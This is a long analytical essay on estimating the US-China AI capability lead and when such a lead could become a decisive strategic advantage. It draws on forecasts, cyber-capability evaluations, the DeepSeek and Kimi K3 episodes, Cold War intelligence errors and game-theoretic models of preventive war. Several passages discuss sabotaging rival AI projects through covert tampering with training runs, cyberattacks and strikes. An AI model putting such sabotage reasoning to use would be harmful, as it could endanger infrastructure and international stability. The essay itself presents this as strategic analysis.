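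The same difficulty came up in Epoch AI's April 2026 study of whether capabilities had accelerated. Epoch AI tried eight kinds of curve, including one that reaches infinity on a definite date, and checked how well each predicted scores up to six months ahead. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted scores best on the three measures that had sped up. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the growth rate precisely.

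### A forecast that depends on the assessment

The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within a week of METR's publication. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI had progressed at 1.7 times its historical rate, based on 80% of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration. Under their model, this had less than a 4% chance of happening by November 2026, even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress.

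They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean roughly AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their methods give these dates for the AI researcher:

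| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending the research speed-up per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| The full model, adjusted to match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

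The dates are close together, but several methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data, so one error could shift most of them. The last row is the most vulnerable to error. If AI caused under half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argued, the speed-up due to AI would be below 1.45, and the model's February date would no longer apply. The first row is less vulnerable because it assumes only that the recent pace continues, whatever caused it. But nobody has shown that research judgement will keep improving at a steady rate until it surpasses that of the best people.

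### The same lead in months with a wider gap

The faster effective compute grows, the larger the capability gap that a given lead in months represents. A six-month lead is a 3.2-fold lead in effective compute if frontier effective compute grows tenfold a year, and a tenfold lead if it grows a hundredfold. If the leader's model completes the 50-step task 53% of the time, the model of a follower six months behind completes it 41% of the time at the slower growth rate and 28% at the faster one. Delegating the one-hour task to the follower's model saves about five minutes in the first case and loses time in the second.

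On Anthropic's index, the company's models have gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before. Being six months behind them used to mean a gap of 7 or 8 points and now means 14 or 15.

If AI research feeds back on itself, the gap can widen without any change in the lag. Suppose both sides have equal and constant chips, and the leader's algorithmic efficiency grows as

A(t) = 1 / (1 − t/12)

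where t is in months. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The follower goes through exactly the same growth three months later, so the lead ratio is (15 − t) / (12 − t).

| Month | Leader's efficiency | Follower's efficiency | Lead ratio | Actual lag | Lead from the formula at the current growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 3 months | 2.6 months |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3 months | 2.1 months |
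| 11 | 12 | 3 | 4 | 3 months | 1.4 months |
| 11.5 | 24 | 3.4 | 7 | 3 months | 1.0 months |

Efficiency would be infinite in month 12, so the formula must fail before then. It also leaves out diminishing returns. Including them wouldn't necessarily make the gap smaller. With r = 2 and the same end date, growth starts faster and every ratio in the table is squared, so the ratio would be 16 by month 11.

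The constant lag is also an assumption. A follower whose AI researchers were weaker would fall further behind in months as well. Theft would shorten the lag. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model's weights.

A lead measured in months can therefore stay the same while the gap in ability grows from barely noticeable to very large. The last column of the table shows a worse problem. An analyst who applied the usual formula with an up-to-date growth rate would see the estimated lead fall from 2.6 months to 1.0, as if the follower were catching up, while the leader's advantage in effective compute grew from 1.3-fold to sevenfold.

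## When a capability lead would be decisive

A wide gap in ability doesn't by itself give the leader power over its rivals. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient for complete world domination", in the wording of *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading-group discussion of the book. The holder might never use this advantage, and whether an advantage is decisive depends on what everyone else has. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology capable of conquering the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today.

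A state could impose its will on rivals without dominating the world. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts, but they would keep a working nuclear deterrent, which a state with a "strategic monopoly" could also overcome.

The argument that a lead in AI would produce either kind of advantage needs four premises:

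1. The leader reaches some critical level of capability first.
2. It turns that capability into usable power before the follower arrives.
3. The follower's existing forces and countermeasures can't offset that power.
4. The leader is willing and able to use it.

If each premise has a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 24%.

### The case that a few months could be enough

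In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. If AI speeds progress up to 10 to 100 times its pace in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be equivalent to those 30 years. Kokotajlo equated a six-month lead with 15 to 150 years of industrial progress, but a speed-up of 10 to 100 times gives only 5 to 50.

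In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo later withdrew a key part of his argument because shared progress also shortens leads. If public research made everyone ten times as fast, a one-year lead would shrink to 1.2 months. The lead needed for a decisive advantage would fall from 30 years to 3, so the leader would still have only a thirtieth of the lead it needed.

The leader gets closer to a decisive lead only if it keeps many of its new ideas to itself. If neither side shared anything, the lead could stay at one year, which would be enough at 30 times the normal pace of progress. This could happen if AI did most of its developer's research, since most of the new ideas would then come from inside the company.

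In the AI Futures Project's model, enlarging the research workforce 1,000-fold, with AIs as good as the best human researchers, makes such research progress only 25 times as fast, because there isn't enough compute for all the experiments. At that pace, 14 months would be equivalent to 30 years. The three-to-six-month American lead that the group forecasts would be equivalent to 6 to 12 years. That might still be enough, since Kokotajlo argued only that 30 years would suffice.

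Shulman (2011) expected a much larger effect. In his view, a rival a few months behind at the start of an intelligence explosion could end up many technological generations behind, which could let the leader safely disarm even a nuclear-armed rival. This depends on extremely fast progress. In the reading-group discussion, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that very rapid change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to expect AI to produce one if change were slower.

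### From ability to usable power

Faster research doesn't speed up everything a military needs. Suppose a weapons programme normally takes 12 months of design and 18 months of testing, production and training. If AI makes the design work 25 times as fast and changes nothing else, the programme takes 18.5 months instead of 30, which is only 1.6 times as fast. AI could also improve factories and replace some tests with simulations, but the people who run the factories and tests would have to agree first, and new machinery takes time to build.

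Battleships illustrate the difference between having a better weapon and having enough of it. Britain's HMS Dreadnought, which outclassed every earlier battleship, entered service in 1906. Germany had nothing similar until 1909, so Britain had a lead of almost three years. But it had only one such battleship for most of that time, because its next ones also entered service in 1909.

Software is easy to copy, but running it takes chips. RAND compares AI systems to remote employees and argues that a country with ten times as much compute can employ about ten times as many. On this view, widespread use matters more than having the best model, so a country whose models are only slightly better could still have a large advantage if it has much more compute. But extra copies are useful only if companies and armies can find work for them, and RAND's comparison doesn't show how quickly they would.

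### Nuclear forces and sabotage

A rival with nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike has a strong deterrent against a leader with almost any advantage in AI. To get a strategic monopoly, the leader would have to find the rival's submarines and mobile launchers, or shoot down nearly everything they fired. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might eventually make this possible. They also point out that the American Strategic Defense Initiative failed to produce a working missile defence of this kind despite a large investment.

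The required reliability is very high. Suppose a rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and the leader has a 95% chance of destroying each before it can fire. If the chances are independent, the leader destroys all ten only 60% of the time. To have a 95% chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.5% chance against each one. It would also have to trust those figures without ever having tried the attack.

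Nuclear weapons are less useful against smaller demands. A government might not risk its own destruction over a crippled electricity grid or a lost trade dispute, and the country with the AI lead would know this. Deterrence is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that a lead would produce a strategic monopoly than to doubt that it would produce subnuclear dominance.

The follower could also attack the AI project itself. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. In their account, any state that tried to gain a monopoly through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project. They could begin with espionage and covert tampering, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, and finally use missiles. Covert tampering might be hard to detect, because training runs sometimes go wrong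 for ordinary reasons. Building a data centre underground would give some protection, but it could take three to five times as long, and rivals could interfere during construction.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's, as precedents for sabotaging a rival's AI project. But it argues that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and can sabotage it. A rival that relied on public test scores could miss an unreleased model until it was too late. Several American companies are also close to the frontier, so disabling one project might leave the country's lead almost unchanged.

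Rivals may also lose the means of sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better surveillance and security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impractical. States could then threaten only missile strikes, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. So sabotage is a serious obstacle to a decisive advantage, but an analyst can't assume that it would work or that a rival would dare to try it.

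### Having an advantage without using it

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to catch up, which is a very long time by the standards of AI leads. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union in 1947, before it had a bomb, but the government didn't do it.

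Historians can't settle whether an attack would have worked. One participant in the reading group thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had used its bombs without restraint. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its army, territory and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. This uncertainty is a reason not to attack, because a government offered equal chances of global supremacy and destruction would probably decline, even if its advantage was real.

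Astral Codex Ten suggests that a superintelligence might bring about a bloodless change of regime, which a government could find much more acceptable than bombing cities. The leader would still have to control its AI well enough to use it. A company would also need its government's cooperation, or enough influence to act without it, so its lead over a foreign rival isn't automatically its country's lead.

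### What happened with cyberattacks in 2026

Hacking is a good test of these premises because software is much faster to deploy than weapons. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, saying that it was unusually good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that the claim was half right. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, which mostly test exploitation, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

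The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations in May were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits to search for them. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability. CEPA's *The Myths of Mythos* argues that countries with major signals intelligence agencies have probably had similar abilities for years, and that AI mainly makes them cheaper. If so, the model matters less to a rival government than to criminals.

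American competitors seemed to catch up within weeks. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as powerful as Mythos. But Epoch AI found that the ordinary GPT-5.5 was clearly behind Mythos at developing exploits. Some early comparisons had made the two companies look equal because they used an older version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

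Chinese developers took longer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, estimates a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. But the models it matched were all older than Mythos Preview. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, scored 32.2% in a British and American study, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

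If Chinese developers stay four to seven months behind the American trend, and Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of it, they would match the model roughly 11 to 14 months after its release, between March and June 2027. Using Epoch AI's full interval widens the range to 7 to 20 months. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jump, so even this range may be too narrow.

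Defenders made uneven use of the time they had. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, says that about 50 partner organisations found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in the first weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the Firefox browser. Projects that depend on volunteers did much worse. Open-source maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

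By September, Anthropic had counted 26,153 possible flaws. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) noted that Anthropic's public ledger listed only 202 as fixed, although its dashboard gave 421. Garrity works for a security company that sells information about vulnerabilities. Even at the dashboard's rate of about 84 fixes a month, fixing the rest would take 25 years. The true backlog is smaller, since some findings are mistakes or trivial, and some fixes may have gone unrecorded. But people have to check the findings before anyone can fix them, and Anthropic acknowledged that it had confirmed many flaws it had no capacity to report.

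A fix also protects only those who install it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that operators of critical infrastructure can take years or even decades to update their software, sometimes because they can't interrupt the system or because its maker no longer exists. Seven months was plenty of time to repair a browser, but even 20 months would probably be too short to update many power and water systems.

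Mythos Preview gave the United States a useful advantage, but there is little sign that it was decisive. Skilled people still had to direct the models, and AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack. China kept its own hackers and its nuclear weapons. Its government still took the models seriously. Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber in September as risks to China's critical infrastructure, but didn't allege that anyone had used them against it (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*).

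### Comparing the lead with the time needed to use it

Suppose the leader is L months ahead and needs D months to deploy a new ability. The follower needs F months to field an effective response once it has the same ability. The leader then has usable power without an effective answer for

L + F − D months

If both sides have to build the same weapon, F and D may be equal, in which case the leader keeps its full lead. If the follower only needs the model itself to defend its systems, F could be close to zero. A response that doesn't depend on the new ability, such as sabotage or an existing nuclear force, could come even sooner.

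The table below assumes a six-month lead and an F of zero. It also assumes that the leader is willing to act, that it needs two months of unanswered power to get its way, and that existing forces can't stop it.

| Position of the critical level | Deployment takes 1 month | Deployment takes 5 months | Deployment takes 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides passed it long ago | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
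| The leader has just reached it | Decisive: 5 months without an answer | Useful: 1 month without an answer | Irrelevant: the follower is ready a year earlier |
| The leader is a year away from it | Useful: time to prepare | Useful: early preparation could make the lead decisive | Useful only if preparation shortens deployment a great deal |

Even an analyst who knows the lead exactly may not know which entry applies. In the earlier worked example, the lead was 9.2 months, with a 90% range of 3 to 15. If F is zero, the chance that this lead exceeds the deployment time is 95% for a deployment time of 3 months, 80% for 6, 23% for 12 and 1% for 18. Misjudging the deployment time can therefore change the estimated chance from 95% to 1%, even if the analyst is right about the rival's chips and algorithms.

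Nobody knows where the critical level is, either. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* asserts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage, but it gives analysts no way to judge whether a particular model is capable enough to do so. The level also changes as rivals improve their defences. Test scores can reveal errors in an estimated lead, but nobody could safely test what level is needed to disarm a nuclear power.

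The capability level and the lead both depend on the kind of work. CAISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on hacking and six months behind overall. A country could be ahead in software and behind in making drones, or have excellent models but an army that takes years to adopt them. An overall lead in months averages over these differences.

Uncertainties multiply here as they do in the lead ratio, but the factors are probabilities that analysts have little evidence to estimate. If each of the four premises could have between a 30% and a 90% chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance of a decisive advantage could be anywhere from under 1% to 66%.

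## Deciding on an estimate that may be revised

Governments and companies have to act on estimates of a rival's position, and those estimates can change within a week. DeepSeek in January 2025 and Moonshot in July 2026 each released a model that led many people to lower their estimates of the American lead, and both times some people lowered them too far. American intelligence agencies had made similar mistakes about Soviet weapons, with one estimate too high and another too low.

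### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

In May 2024, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the American lead over China at two or three years. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a report for the bank's clients, describes an assumption in some American circles that China could imitate but not innovate.

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024. Its technical report put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at $2 an hour, and noted that this excluded earlier research and experiments. Few people outside the field paid attention until 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests.

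On 27 January, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that if a model this good cost $6 million, developers would need far fewer chips. President Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment.

The $6 million figure was the main source of confusion. As Mowshowitz explains, people compared the computing cost of one training run with the entire budgets of American companies. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent over $500 million on chips, about 90 times the $6 million figure. DeepSeek's free app also made R1 seem better than it was by showing users the model's reasoning, which was new to most of them. R1 also benefited from its timing, because several American companies were about to release new models. OpenAI released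 o3-mini 11 days after R1, and in Mowshowitz's view it was very clear within two weeks that American companies were still ahead.

Mowshowitz estimates that DeepSeek was roughly eight months behind at the time. On that estimate, anyone who had believed Schmidt's figure had good reason to shorten it a lot, but not to zero. Investors also changed their minds about chips, and in July 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

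### Kimi K3

By the summer of 2026, American officials and AI executives were taking comfort from estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). SemiAnalysis had just called Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Then, on 16 July, Moonshot, a company of about 300 people, released Kimi K3.

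Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, ranked K3 first in front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3's developer, Moonshot, said the model was behind those two overall, but Axios declared the next day that America's commanding lead was gone. Fedasiuk, of the American Enterprise Institute, wrote that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

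Investors reacted quickly again. ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes a market analyst who said that valuation estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by $314 billion. Shares in SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, rose as much as 5.4%.

Officials and advisers offered several explanations for K3's performance:

- David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed American regulation for holding back innovation, as ANI's *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026) reported.
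- A senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model, according to AFP's *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (2026).
- Stan (2026), in *White House*, reported a claim by a White House official that Moonshot had also used banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

These explanations call for different policies. If Moonshot had smuggled chips, the obvious response was to enforce export controls. If it had distilled American models, the response was to restrict access to them. If it had better algorithms, neither measure would help much. Nobody outside Moonshot could tell in the first week how much each had contributed. O'Brien (2026) pointed out in *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* that the company hadn't said what hardware it used.

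Better evidence about K3's abilities arrived within days. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) ranked it second to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, but found that it took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step network attack, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable American models.

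Mowshowitz noted that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend for Chinese models. An analyst who had extended that trend would have had little reason to change the estimate. Moonshot claimed a 2.5-fold improvement in efficiency over K2, its model from a year earlier. That is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range for yearly progress. K3 was also much larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters, and Mowshowitz thinks its size explains many of the gains. He still judged the gap to be the smallest so far.

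Kimi K3's position on the Artificial Analysis index kept changing. It was third in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same model with more post-training, and it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Days later, Artificial Analysis changed its tests and the gap to the leader widened again. A government that adjusted its policy to each of these rankings would have changed direction four times in under four months.

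### The Soviet bomb and the missile gap

General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to 20 years to build an atomic bomb. In July 1948, the CIA gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable.

The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, about ten months before the CIA's earliest date. The CIA had expected the bomb to take five years from July 1948, but it took 14 months, an error of more than a factor of four. On 3 September, an American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the test, but the CIA repeated its old dates in a memorandum on 20 September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

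Groves had expected a shortage of uranium to hold the Soviet Union back, because the United States and Britain had tried to buy up the best ore. But the Soviet Union found enough in Eastern Europe and its own territory. It also had the American design from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, so it didn't have to repeat all the research. Truman responded by ordering work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950.

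The missile gap was an error in the opposite direction. In 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, with a rocket of the same type. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American intelligence estimates changed as follows:

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
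|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes in service between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Possibly 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in service |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers, with little increase expected soon |

Even the last estimate was probably too high, since the Soviet Union seems to have had only a handful of the missiles. The analysts had estimated how many Soviet industry could build, but Khrushchev had chosen to build very few of that model. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country. The first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the spy plane flights combined, and later satellites showed that most of the suspected launch sites didn't exist.

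By then the supposed gap had affected American policy. John F. Kennedy had campaigned on it in 1960, and the government had sped up its missile programmes. In October 1961, a senior defence official publicly described how far ahead the United States really was. The Soviet Union began sending missiles to Cuba the following summer, and many historians think it did so partly to make up for its weakness. So the revision, though it reassured Washington, may have made Moscow more willing to take risks.

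### Where the comparison fails

Analysts of Chinese AI could repeat both mistakes. Chips, like uranium in Groves's estimate, are a scarce input that their owners hope to deny to a rival. Distillation and leaks save a follower work, much as Fuchs's information did. A forecast based on the capacity of Chinese factories may also be far above their actual output.

Satellites could settle the missile gap because missiles need launch pads, and finding no launch pads is good evidence that there are no missiles. Satellites can also show that a rival has no large data centre in a certain place, but they can't show that it has no better algorithm. A nuclear test spreads detectable dust, while a developer can finish a training run and tell nobody. It is therefore hard to imagine a single source of evidence that would settle the AI lead in the same way.

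Copying is also much faster with software. Even with the American design, the Soviet Union needed years to build reactors and chemical plants. A developer that already has the chips can use a newly learned training method in its next run. An estimate that was accurate last month may therefore be wrong now if one researcher has since changed jobs.

AI analysts have an advantage over the CIA because anyone can test the models. Companies sell access to them, and some publish the weights. Analysts corrected the worst misreadings of R1 and K3 within about two weeks, while the missile gap lasted almost four years. A two-week delay would have done the American government very little harm in either case, so it makes sense to wait for independent tests before changing policy in response to a new model.

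### A six-month pause

Suppose the leader is considering a six-month pause in its frontier research. It estimates its lead at 9.2 months, with a standard deviation of 3.8 months, as in the earlier example, which combined errors in chips, training runs and methods. If the follower keeps moving at the frontier's usual pace, a true lead of less than six months would be gone by the end of the pause. Six months is 0.84 standard deviations below the estimate, so on a bell curve the chance that the true lead is that short is about 20%.

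The risk falls quickly if the follower also slows, either because it has agreed to or because it depends on the leader's new models. If the pause lasts T months and the follower moves at a fraction s of its usual speed, the lead shrinks by s × T months. This table gives the chance that nothing is left:

| Length of the pause | Follower at full speed | Follower at half speed | Follower also stops |
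|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5% | 2% | 1% |
| 6 months | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 9 months | 48% | 11% | 1% |
| 12 months | 77% | 20% | 1% |

The 1% in the last column is the chance that the follower is already ahead.

Whether a 20% risk is acceptable depends on what the leader would do with the time. By a simple calculation, the six-month pause is worthwhile if the harm it prevents is more than a fifth of the harm from losing the lead. If the follower slows to half speed, that threshold falls to a twentieth.

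One discovery could change the answer. The follower's secret method from the earlier example, which cut the estimated lead to 4.8 months, would raise the risk from 20% to 62%. If the leader found that its own training was three times as efficient as it had assumed, the lead would be 13.6 months and the risk only 2%. A pause that the leader reviews every month and can end early is therefore safer than one of fixed length, though a follower that keeps its best model private could still overtake the leader before the leader noticed.

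The main proposals of 2026 involve longer delays, such as the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain without losing the American lead. Two years at half speed would reduce the lead by 12 months, as much as a one-year stop, if Chinese developers continued at the same pace. In this example, the chance of losing the whole lead would be 77% for a one-year delay and almost 100% for a two-year delay. The risk would stay at 20% only if Chinese developers lost six months of progress for a one-year delay and 18 months for a two-year delay.

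Amodei's plan therefore needs either a lead much longer than nine months or some way of slowing China as well. Lifland's case for an international agreement is even stronger, because it assumes a slowdown of many years. By contrast, even if every American developer had matched the six-week postponement that Anthropic announced in November, the risk in this example would have risen only from about 1% to 2%.

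### Why a rival might attack first

A rival will make its own estimate of the lead and may decide to act before the leader gets further ahead. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when both could avoid the losses of a war by agreeing to its likely result in advance.

Suppose the leader and the follower dispute something worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 10. War is then worth 40 to each side on average, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the follower between 40 and 60. Fearon identified two main reasons they might fail to agree on one.

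One obstacle to a settlement is private information. Suppose the follower has a secret training method and thinks it has a 65% chance of winning a war. It will refuse any share below 55%. The leader has secrets of its own and thinks the follower's chance is 35%, so it will offer at most 45%. No division satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 30 points and they would lose only 20 points in total by fighting.

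They could compare their evidence, but each has reasons to hide or distort it. A leader would want to seem less advanced if it fears sabotage, and more advanced if it wants to attract investors or deter a rival, as Khrushchev did. An honest disclosure can also weaken the side that makes it. Pachocki and McCandlish acknowledged this problem when they published their companies' figures.

The other reason is that neither side can bind itself to keep a promise. Suppose both agree that the follower's chance of winning is 50% today and will fall to 20% once the leader finishes a new AI system. War today is worth 40 to the follower. After the system is finished, the leader will have no reason to concede more than 30. It could promise 40 now, but nothing would stop it from breaking that promise later, so the follower does better by fighting today. The follower has this incentive whenever its chance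 of winning will fall by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, unless the leader can hand over enough immediately.

Better estimates can help when the problem is private information, but not when it is broken promises. An accurate estimate could even make an attack more likely if it convinced the follower that its own position was about to collapse.

### How a revision opens a window

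Sabotage raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the follower loses 20 if it disables the leader's project, including any retaliation, and 50 if it faces a decisive advantage. If the sabotage is sure to work, it is the better choice whenever the chance of a decisive advantage is above 40%. Suppose also that the leader needs 12 months to deploy its new system, and that its advantage is decisive if its lead is longer than that.

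With an estimated lead of 9.2 months, the chance is 23%, and the follower does better by waiting. If the follower learns that the leader's methods are three times as efficient as it thought, its estimate of the lead rises to 13.6 months and the chance to 66%. Sabotage then seems better than waiting, even though the leader's data centres haven't changed. If the follower instead learns that its own methods are three times as efficient as it thought, the chance falls to 3%.

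Chinese observers had a surprise of this kind in April 2026. JPMorganChase reports that some of them called Anthropic's Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek".

A follower that fears ruin may act on the worst case instead of the most likely one. If it would lose 1,000 instead of 50 from a decisive American advantage, sabotage is its better choice whenever the chance of that advantage is above 2%. It would therefore still choose sabotage after the reassuring revision, which leaves a 3% chance. A modest best estimate of the lead isn't enough to make the leader safe, because the follower may care only about the top of the range.

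Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait, because a state can attack later but can't undo an attack. In the example with a 66% chance that the threat is real, the follower loses 20 by attacking now and 33 on average by never attacking. It could instead wait a month for evidence that settles the question, then attack only if the threat is real. If the opportunity to attack is still there, this reduces the average loss to about 13, since a third of the time no attack is needed. Waiting is better than attacking now as long as the chance of losing the opportunity during that month is below about 34%. Waiting is less valuable in practice, because real evidence would rarely settle the question in a month. If the follower could lose 1,000 by not attacking, waiting makes sense only if the opportunity is almost certain to last.

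American officials faced a closing window of this kind in 1950. In NSC-68, a secret review of policy toward the Soviet Union, they estimated that the Soviets could have 200 atomic bombs by mid-1954. They considered a preventive war and rejected it, partly because they doubted that an attack would force a surrender. They recommended a large military build-up instead.

RAND's proposed "rideout" strategy for AI similarly avoids relying on a single estimate. As JPMorganChase describes it, the United States would reduce the risk that a rival attacks its AI projects and prepare to limit the harm if the rival gained a military advantage from AI first. Hardened data centres and better-protected power grids would be useful whether the American lead was 15 months or zero.
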